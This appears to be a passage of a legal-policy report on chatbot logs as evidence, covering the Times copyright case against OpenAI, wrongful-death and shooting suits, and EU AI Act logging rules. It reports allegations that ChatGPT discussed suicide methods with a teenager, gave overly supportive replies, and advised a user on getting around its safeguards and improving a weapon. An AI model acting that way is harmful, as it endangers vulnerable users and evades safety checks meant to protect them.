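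OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. It offered to search the conversations itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work. The publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of search terms and could not have checked the conversations it left out. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

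Before producing the logs, OpenAI had to de-identify them by removing or masking details that could reveal who a user is. De-identified logs can still show a copied paragraph. But if account details are also removed, investigators cannot tell whether one person was behind 50 suspicious chats, or whether someone who read articles through ChatGPT later canceled a subscription.

OpenAI went much further than that in the version it delivered in December 2025. It used an AI tool, with extra layers of masking, to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and told OpenAI at a hearing in January that the data was "unusable". A week later, with one week left before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. The publishers complain that it still masks some of their names and web domains.

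Such redactions can make copying look rarer than it was, but they are very unlikely to create false matches. If ChatGPT repeated a paragraph about a senator and the tool masked the senator's name in the middle, software that looks for long runs of identical words could miss the match. A masked web address could also hide which newspaper's site ChatGPT had visited.

The sample also changed after the two sides had agreed how to draw it. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had deleted over a million of the chosen conversations, about 5%, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, the replacements make up roughly 9% of the sample, though the publishers say 10%. Replacing conversations matters more if the missing ones were atypical. The publishers say they were, and that the new sample contains too few conversations in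 which ChatGPT fetched web pages.

### The 88 million older logs

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI staff had assembled for Project Giraffe, an internal effort that studied regurgitation and produced the filter.

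Logs from after the filter can show what copied text still reached users, but the older logs are better evidence of what the models produced when nothing was blocking them. OpenAI objected that the collections were incomplete and unrepresentative, a reasonable concern because employees put them together for another purpose. Even a collection of 88 million is no substitute for a random sample. It also contains no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, so the publishers still rely mainly on the disputed 20 million for evidence of that kind of copying.

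In May 2026 OpenAI said that since April 2025 the larger collection had been on a computer it provided for inspecting training data. The publishers replied that OpenAI had spent months opposing the collection's release on privacy grounds, so the company either did not know it had provided the data or had kept quiet about it.

### What 24 matches can show

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 (0.00012%) that repeated the publishers' articles verbatim, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The expert for the Times and the Daily News group found nearly the same rate, 0.00011%.

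If the sample were perfectly random, the true rate would be between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million, using the usual 95% margin, or roughly 7,700 to 17,900 cases of regurgitation in 10 billion conversations. So the same evidence supports both OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is extremely rare and a claim that it has happened thousands of times. Even if the expert had found no matches, there could have been up to about 1,500 cases in 10 billion conversations.

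The 120 million conversations the publishers originally wanted would have narrowed the range to about 1.0 to 1.4 per million, if the rate stayed the same. That is a modest gain for six times as many private conversations. A larger sample matters more to a small publisher. OpenAI puts the rate for the Intercept, a news website, at 0.000002%, or about two matches in all 108 million conversations. With two matches, the true rate could be as low as an eighth of the estimate or more than three times as high.

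A larger sample would not correct for conversations that could never be selected. If users had deleted 10% of all chats, and those chats contained regurgitation 20 times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 3.5 per million, almost three times the estimate and well outside the margin of error. No public evidence shows a difference anywhere near that large. Wang ordered a sampling exercise to investigate the deletions, but its results are redacted in the publishers' motion. The publishers have also demanded millions of deleted chats, as Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, but they say OpenAI told them it cannot restore them.

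The rate of regurgitation also depends on which conversations are counted. Most people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe or help with code give it no reason to repeat a news article. If 1% of the 20 million conversations concerned the news, and all 24 matches came from those, the rate among them would be 120 per million. OpenAI's figure is a fair measure of how often regurgitation occurs across all conversations, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT repeats an article when somebody asks about one.

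The experts also tried to make the models regurgitate articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 responses. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some on models not open to the public. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those. These experiments are evidence of what the models can reproduce when someone tries to extract articles, but only logs can show what ordinary users received.

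How much the rate matters depends on the claim. One matching log can be enough to show that ChatGPT repeated a particular passage. The larger claim, that OpenAI unlawfully copied articles to train its models, does not require ChatGPT to have repeated them. But OpenAI uses the low rate to argue that its training was *fair use*, an exception in American copyright law. It argues that a product that almost never displays the articles cannot replace them.

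### Evidence of lost readers

Chat logs provide little evidence about lost readers because they record what a person asked ChatGPT, but not which website the person would otherwise have visited. OpenAI therefore hired an economist, Avi Goldfarb, who used data on individuals to study whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' sites. He found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his study without doing one of their own.

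Goldfarb's approach is much better than citing the Times's record number of subscribers, as OpenAI also does, since the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The strength of his approach depends on how well he accounted for differences between people who adopt a chatbot and people who don't. Enthusiastic adopters may have been reading more news each year anyway, which could hide a loss.

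The publishers have an internal Microsoft metric showing that people clicked through to their sites less often from the company's Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine, according to PPC Land (2026). The figures are redacted in the public version of the brief. The comparison is useful because one company measured both products, but it would be stronger if both had received the same kinds of question.

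Proof that the publishers lost readers might not establish a harm that the law recognizes. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so OpenAI argues that losing readers who wanted only the facts doesn't count. The publishers respond that a party claiming fair use must prove that its use does not harm the market for their articles, including the market for licensing them to AI companies. Stein should rule in the coming months on whether some or all of the case goes to trial in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

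### The sanctions motion

In September 2024 OpenAI told Wang that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The publishers' lawyers and experts then made repeated trips to San Francisco to search the data on laptops in a single room. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, declared that the company also had no way to search a large set of chat logs for specific content.

The publishers allege that both statements were false. According to their July 2026 motion, Monaco testified in April 2026 that OpenAI could search chat logs and had already searched for the publishers' content. They say that by June 2023 OpenAI had also assembled the 78 million conversations and removed personal details from them. Redactions cover most of the testimony, so the public cannot check how far it supports these accusations.

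Much may depend on what OpenAI meant by searching. Searching 78 million prepared conversations is a far smaller job than searching tens of billions of compressed ones, and OpenAI had told the court that Project Giraffe addressed a different but closely related question. But if the publishers' account of the testimony is right, Wang and the publishers spent more than eight months on the sample of 20 million without knowing that OpenAI had a larger, searchable collection ready.

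In the motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations and almost all logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. They say OpenAI compressed tens of billions more on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable. Compression is less serious than deletion because OpenAI can restore compressed logs at some expense, and did so for the sample. The publishers' most damaging allegation is that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang's May 2025 order.

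The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. That would be a severe penalty, because the publishers' own experts found very little regurgitation in the surviving logs. An adverse inference under Rule 37(e) requires proof of intent, so the publishers also argue that OpenAI disobeyed court orders.

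OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called these "blatantly false allegations" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its formal response in August, OpenAI said the publishers had mischaracterized events and were objecting to routine practices in a hard-fought case (summarized in Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). Microsoft, which the publishers do not accuse of destroying anything, warned that penalizing OpenAI could unfairly damage its own defense.

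Wang ruled that Monaco's answers and the objections of OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" his first round of testimony, in January 2026, and ordered him to testify again. She has not found that OpenAI lied about its ability to search the logs or destroyed any on purpose. The sanctions motion was still pending in early September, and no decision appears to have followed. The publishers are waiting for that decision before requesting judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's responses.

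Few claimants could afford such a dispute. O'Brien and Noveck report that The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity.

### The privacy objection

OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week, and almost none of them are involved in the lawsuit. Some ask ChatGPT about illnesses, debts or marriages. OpenAI had told users that they could delete their chats, so some may have typed things they would not have written otherwise. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Keeping deleted chats also gives hackers more to steal, even if no lawyer reads them.

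De-identification reduces these risks but cannot remove them. A conversation that mentions a rare disease, a small employer and a custody hearing may identify its author even without a name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Two New York Times reporters used the searches to identify one of these people, a widow in Georgia. AOL had grouped three months of searches by person, which made her much easier to trace than the author of a single chat would be. But a long conversation can contain as much personal detail as months of searches.

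Wang answered that several protections applied. The publishers would get 20 million conversations instead of 120 million, OpenAI would de-identify them first, and a protective order would limit who could see them. OpenAI says its own controls also restrict copying and printing. Stein agreed. He thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the subjects of the wiretaps in a case OpenAI had cited, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

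This is a good answer for the sample, which contains only one in a thousand conversations if OpenAI holds 20 billion. It is less convincing for the 2025 order to keep deleted chats, which covered far more people and applied to conversations that OpenAI would not normally have kept. Stein responded that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. That may settle what users had legally accepted, but many of them probably never read the agreement.

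The courts had a strong reason to act quickly anyway, because they could later let OpenAI delete chats that proved irrelevant but could not recover chats it had already erased. A neutral expert might have reduced the privacy harm by searching unredacted logs on OpenAI's computers and giving the publishers only the matches and the totals. The publishers would still have needed some say over the search terms and a way to check a random sample of the conversations the expert withheld.

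## Chat transcripts in suits over suicide and violence, 2024 to 2026

Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths since October 2024, when a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A family may need only one person's conversations, but it needs all of them, whereas The New York Times needed millions of users' conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT copied its articles. In the best-known of these suits against OpenAI over a death, both sides rely on the same chats.

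### Two ways to count Adam Raine's chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the chats when they searched his devices, and sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to draft a note.

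OpenAI answered that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). The Washington Post did its own count from account data that the family's lawyers provided, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

| Item | Source | Count |
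|---|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | Edelson PC | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | Edelson PC | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | Edelson PC | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% | Edelson PC | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 90% | Edelson PC | 23 |
| Times ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help | OpenAI, in Claims Journal | More than 100 |
| ChatGPT's warnings against suicide | Washington Post, in Free Press Journal | 74 |

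These figures could all be right. A reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide, so ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions may include many of the replies that OpenAI cites in its defense. A single reply could also urge Adam to get help and then give him dangerous information, and each side could count it in its favor. OpenAI's total may exceed the Post's because it includes suggestions to talk to trusted people as well as crisis services, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

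The timing of the replies, which a complete, dated transcript can establish, matters more than the totals. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but eventually give an answer that breaks the company's rules. If most of the 100 referrals came in the early months, they would support the family's claim that the safeguards wore down. Referrals that continued until the last night would help OpenAI.

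The lawyers also say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. If "a few dozen" means about 35, the flagged share stayed near 1%. The rise is weak evidence that his conversations were becoming darker, although 20 flagged messages a week are more alarming than two.

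### What an automated flag proves

The lawyers present the flags as a record that OpenAI's systems made while Adam was alive. The lawyers attribute at least one score to the Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful content. OpenAI also offers this tool to outside developers, so anyone with a copy of Adam's chats could run them through it today. OpenAI's own logs would be the best evidence of which flags existed at the time and whether any employee saw them.

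That difference affects what the family can prove the company knew. In the tobacco case, the appeals judges doubted that a court could combine what scattered employees knew, and a score that nobody read is even further from knowledge. But negligence does not require actual knowledge, and a company that built a detector will struggle to argue that the danger was undetectable. The family's strict product liability claims depend less on knowledge. One of their arguments, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

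OpenAI can reasonably argue that not every flag should count as a warning to the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims the tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, and the company has estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose the tool catches 99.8% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. In a million messages, it would catch 499 of the 500 that contain real signs and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so four flags in five would be wrong. The argument is much weaker for 377 flags on one account. A novelist writing about suicide might collect that many, but a person reading the chats could quickly tell the novelist from a user at risk.

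The tool also missed the most important message, a photograph of his preparations that Adam sent ChatGPT a few hours before his mother found his body. It scored the photograph 0% for self-harm. Software that scores each message separately can miss a danger that is obvious from the preceding months. The family's lawyers say OpenAI could also analyze whole conversations. OpenAI's internal records would show whether it ran that analysis on Adam's account and what the result was.

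### What else bears on causation

Even a complete transcript cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Under California law, his parents have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, though not that it was the only cause.

The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that its model GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may have had the same tendency, but the admission does not establish that.

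The lawyers also allege that OpenAI weakened its guidelines twice. In May 2024 it replaced a rule to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction to keep talking, and in February 2025 it removed the subject from its list of prohibited content. Adam's use rose sharply after the second change. An expert can't separate the effect of the new guidelines from that of Adam's own decline using his history alone, but OpenAI could compare many users at similar risk before and after each change. Published guidelines describe only how a model is supposed to behave. To find out what Adam's model was doing, an expert would need the model version, hidden instructions and safety settings for each conversation.

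Test results are another kind of internal evidence. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-question tests about self-harm instructions and 73.5% on later tests that used longer conversations. This supports the claim that the first tests missed a weakness. If the later tests also used harder questions, however, the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Test scores also cannot establish how often the safeguards failed for Adam.

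OpenAI relies heavily on Adam's history. He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex. Medical records and testimony from the people he said he approached would help check these statements, which are only what a teenager told a chatbot.

Other claimants use medical history in opposite ways. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced a suit over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. It says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, which makes ChatGPT a more plausible explanation. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder argues that ChatGPT worsened his existing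 delusions. An existing illness offers another possible cause, but it can also make a person easier to harm. The lack of a diagnosis is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many people who die by suicide were never diagnosed.

### The coordinated cases

The court has not yet tested any of this at trial. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raine case with 11 others (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. The parties could not file discovery motions during the pause, but they still had to negotiate over existing disputes.

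Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the group of cases, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group is still growing and that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, so, like the states that sued Meta, they will need evidence of what the company knew.

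The public may see more of Adam's chats before then. OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted them selectively, and filed the transcripts under seal. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

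After the shooting, OpenAI said it had considered referring the first account to Canadian police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the police. That spring, chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

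Survivors, witnesses and the province's government are suing OpenAI for negligence in federal court in California. They have stronger evidence of OpenAI's knowledge than the Raines do, because the company had identified a problem with the account and banned it. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known would be harder to make about an account that employees had reviewed and discussed.

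The transcripts can show what Van Rootselaar wrote, when she wrote it and how ChatGPT replied. In two articles describing her chats, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards, praised a weapons-related object she had made and later suggested improvements. The full logs can show whether those reports are accurate, whether she raised the same subjects on her second account and whether ChatGPT discouraged her at other times.

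The chat transcripts do not show why OpenAI did not call the police. To learn that, the claimants need the records of the June 2025 review, such as the flags, the messages that reviewers read, their recommendations and the reasons for the final decision. If reviewers saw only a few excerpts, the decision may have been reasonable even if the full transcript looks frightening today. It would be much harder to defend if they read the worst messages and a manager overruled them. Employees made these records months before the shooting, so OpenAI would struggle to withhold them as work product.

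For the second account, the claimants have to show that OpenAI could have recognized her, perhaps from a phone number, device or payment card used for both accounts. Only the company's account and security records can establish that. OpenAI has since promised to improve how it detects repeat offenders and refers threats to police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Those promises are weak evidence that the company was negligent earlier, since a careful company might also change its rules after a disaster.

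Even if the claimants proved that OpenAI should have alerted the police, they would still have to show that officers who received a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting almost eight months later. The best evidence on that question would come from the police.

### Judge Corley's ruling on the chat logs

OpenAI asked the court to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chats secret. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. A party that wants to seal such records must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's usual right of access, and she found that OpenAI had not done so. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the chats.

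Judge Corley granted the claimants' request for narrow redactions of advice about explosives and other weapons, but refused their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health, and Corley considered its replies to such a user central to the case. The two sides have 14 days to propose how to file the weapons passages under seal, and OpenAI must release the rest on 8 December.

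OpenAI also cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. In more than a month, nobody from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

OpenAI's most important argument concerned the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when service providers may disclose the contents of users' communications. The law allows disclosure if the sender or recipient consents, among other exceptions, but courts have generally found no exception for civil subpoenas. If it covered ChatGPT, people injured by a user could find it very hard to get that user's chats from OpenAI. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applied.

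Another judge could decide this question differently, particularly if OpenAI argues it in more detail. Stanford CIS (2026) describes an argument by surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell that the law does cover a prompt sent to an AI service. Congress wrote the law to protect email and also data that people send to outside companies for processing, which supports this argument. But an email provider carries a message to somebody else, while OpenAI's own system receives the prompt and answers it. If OpenAI counts as the recipient, it could consent to disclosure itself.

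### Who controls a dead user's chats

The Raines could read Adam's chats because they had his devices, but the estate of Suzanne Adams had no such access to the chats of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. In August 2025 he killed her at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. It says OpenAI refused to give it his full chat history, so its lawyers had to rely largely on videos he had posted of himself scrolling through conversations.

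Adams was not the user, so her estate has no right to the account. The estate of her son, Soelberg, is in a better position, because an executor takes over much of a dead person's property and can sometimes consent on their behalf. The two estates are suing OpenAI separately, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the Soelberg case continue in federal court despite the Adams case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The estates' interests may conflict, since his executor might want to keep private the messages her executor most needs.

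Most US states have adopted versions of a model law on digital property after death. An executor can generally obtain a dead person's stored files under it, but the contents of their electronic communications only if the person had consented, for example in a will. The model law's definition of those communications closely follows the Stored Communications Act. If ChatGPT conversations fall outside the definition, an executor could request them much like stored documents. Corley's reasoning would help such an executor, although she was not deciding that question.

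None of this gives a victim's family a right to the chats before it sues. Once it has sued, it can request them in discovery, and National Law Review notes that courts in the copyright litigation have already treated chat logs as ordinary discoverable records. But if the user deleted the chats shortly before dying, relatives have very little time to demand that OpenAI preserve them, because the company usually keeps deleted chats for no more than 30 days.

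### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 more than 900 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations.

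The estimate shows that OpenAI knew by then that very many people in crisis were using its product. It was published six months after Adam died, so his parents would need earlier internal figures to show what the company knew when he died. The estimate also depends on software that recognizes signs of crisis, and better software could raise the rate even if users hadn't changed.

A rate like this cannot show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely. People already in danger may turn to it because it is free and always available, just as people call a crisis line because they are suicidal. If ChatGPT prevented one death for every 10,000 of those 1.35 million people, it would save 135 lives. OpenAI could publish the same 0.15% if ChatGPT instead caused 135 deaths.

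Altman gave another figure in a September 2025 interview, and the Raines' lawyers have used it against the company. He said that about 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. He got this number by assuming that a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide each week worldwide used ChatGPT, because about a tenth of the world's population did. The calculation assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it can't be evidence that ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate.

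With its October estimate, OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. This suggests the replies improved but doesn't show that fewer people died. To measure the effect on deaths, OpenAI could release a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and work with health authorities to compare their deaths and hospital visits with those of users who don't have it yet. Because suicide is rare, the study would need a very large number of users, which OpenAI has. It would also need outcome data from outside the company, because chat logs don't show whether a person died, recovered or stopped using ChatGPT.

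## What the law now makes AI deployers record and disclose

OpenAI chose to erase deleted chats within about 30 days, and Fujitsu chose to log little about remote access to branch accounts. The EU's 2024 AI Act will remove some of these choices by requiring many companies to log what their AI systems do and keep the logs for a minimum period. The Act doesn't entitle an injured person to see those logs, so their value as evidence also depends on the rules for obtaining records in a lawsuit.

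### Which systems the AI Act covers

The logging rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, education, policing, credit scoring and public benefits. They also include AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

A hiring tool like Workday's would be high-risk. But the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Horizon and probably Michigan's fraud software would not count as AI. A European version of nH Predict would probably be high-risk if an insurer used it to run a public health scheme. For private health insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers assessing customers' risk and setting prices, but not deciding claims.

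General chatbots and the software that ranks social media posts are not on the list. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce their duties since August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Those duties do not include keeping users' conversations. Cars fall under separate vehicle rules.

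### Article 12: what the log must contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or major changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The Act does not require a particular format or set of fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*.

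Under Article 12, a hiring tool's log might contain every applicant's score, or only the times the tool ran and the errors it reported. A regulator could reasonably object that nobody can detect discrimination from error messages, but winning that argument years later would not recover the missing scores. Article 12 also does not explicitly require the log to record what a human reviewer did with a score or whom the employer hired. It does not explicitly require the log to be protected against later editing either.

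The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a police watchlist. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone whom police wrongly stopped could use the log to find the image that led to the match and the officers who checked it.

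The minimum log would be less useful for calculating how often the system wrongly matches the people it scans. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 faces in a day and produces ten matches, eight of them wrong. The log would have to record one session and ten images, which is enough to find that 80% of the matches were wrong. It would not have to record the number of faces scanned, so nobody could calculate from it that the system wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000.

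### Articles 19 and 26: who keeps the log

Article 19, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. A hospital would normally keep the log if it runs the software on its own computers, and the provider would if the software runs on the provider's servers. At least one of them should therefore have the duty, but an injured person may not know which, and each may say the other is responsible.

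The retention period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A regulator could argue that a company should keep a hiring tool's logs for at least as long as applicants have to complain. But data-protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and Article 26 allows that law to override the six-month minimum. Datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but a cautious company may well treat it as the normal time to delete logs.

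Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. That would help patients who don't know that software played a part in their case. A separate article lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in some decisions. But the explanation would come from the deployer, and people would have no right under the Act to check it against the log.

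### Article 73: reporting serious incidents

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

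Unlike the American crash-reporting order, which applies whatever caused the crash, the EU rule depends heavily on what the company believes caused the incident. A serious incident counts only if an AI system led to it, directly or indirectly, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes that such a link is reasonably likely. A company that never looks for a link may honestly believe it has nothing to report, so a low number of reports will be weak evidence that a system is safe.

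After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission's draft guidance also covers this duty. The duty should help investigators who need to test the version that caused the harm, although Article 73 does not explicitly require the provider to keep a copy.

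### The July 2026 changes

The logging rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The regulation did not postpone Article 73 itself. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until the new dates, so the reporting duty probably has little effect before then.

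The wording of Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 did not change, but some systems may no longer be subject to parts of them. The Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for AI in regulated products if other product-safety laws offer equivalent protection. It can't limit Article 26 this way, but the logs a deployer must keep will be less useful as evidence if the product records less. AI in machinery will get its own logging rules under a separate law by August 2028. Those rules must reflect the provider's duty to keep logs, but the regulation does not mention the deployer's duty.

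Older systems are a larger gap. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never need a log. Many providers update their software often enough to lose this exemption, but they may dispute which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

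The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain data, as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to do in the copyright case against it. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms. But the office may use the data it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so an injured person could not count on getting evidence from the office.

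### Suing the maker of a defective product

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued in an interview that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims (cited in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation. It applies to products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one.

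The directive treats software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, whereas an American claimant can usually reach discovery with plausible allegations alone. European courts must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. They can also order a company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form.

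Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a man far too much insulin, and the resulting low blood sugar causes brain damage. If his blood tests and the empty cartridge make his claim plausible, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the pump's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. Since this kind of injury is typical of an insulin overdose, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can try to rebut both presumptions but may need the withheld logs to do so.

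The man does not have to prove why the manufacturer withheld the logs. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so if the manufacturer had lawfully deleted the logs before the lawsuit, that probably would not count as a failure to disclose them.

A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this covers products that lack a legally required means of logging. A manufacturer may therefore be worse off if its product cannot log than if it logs everything and deletes the record after six months.

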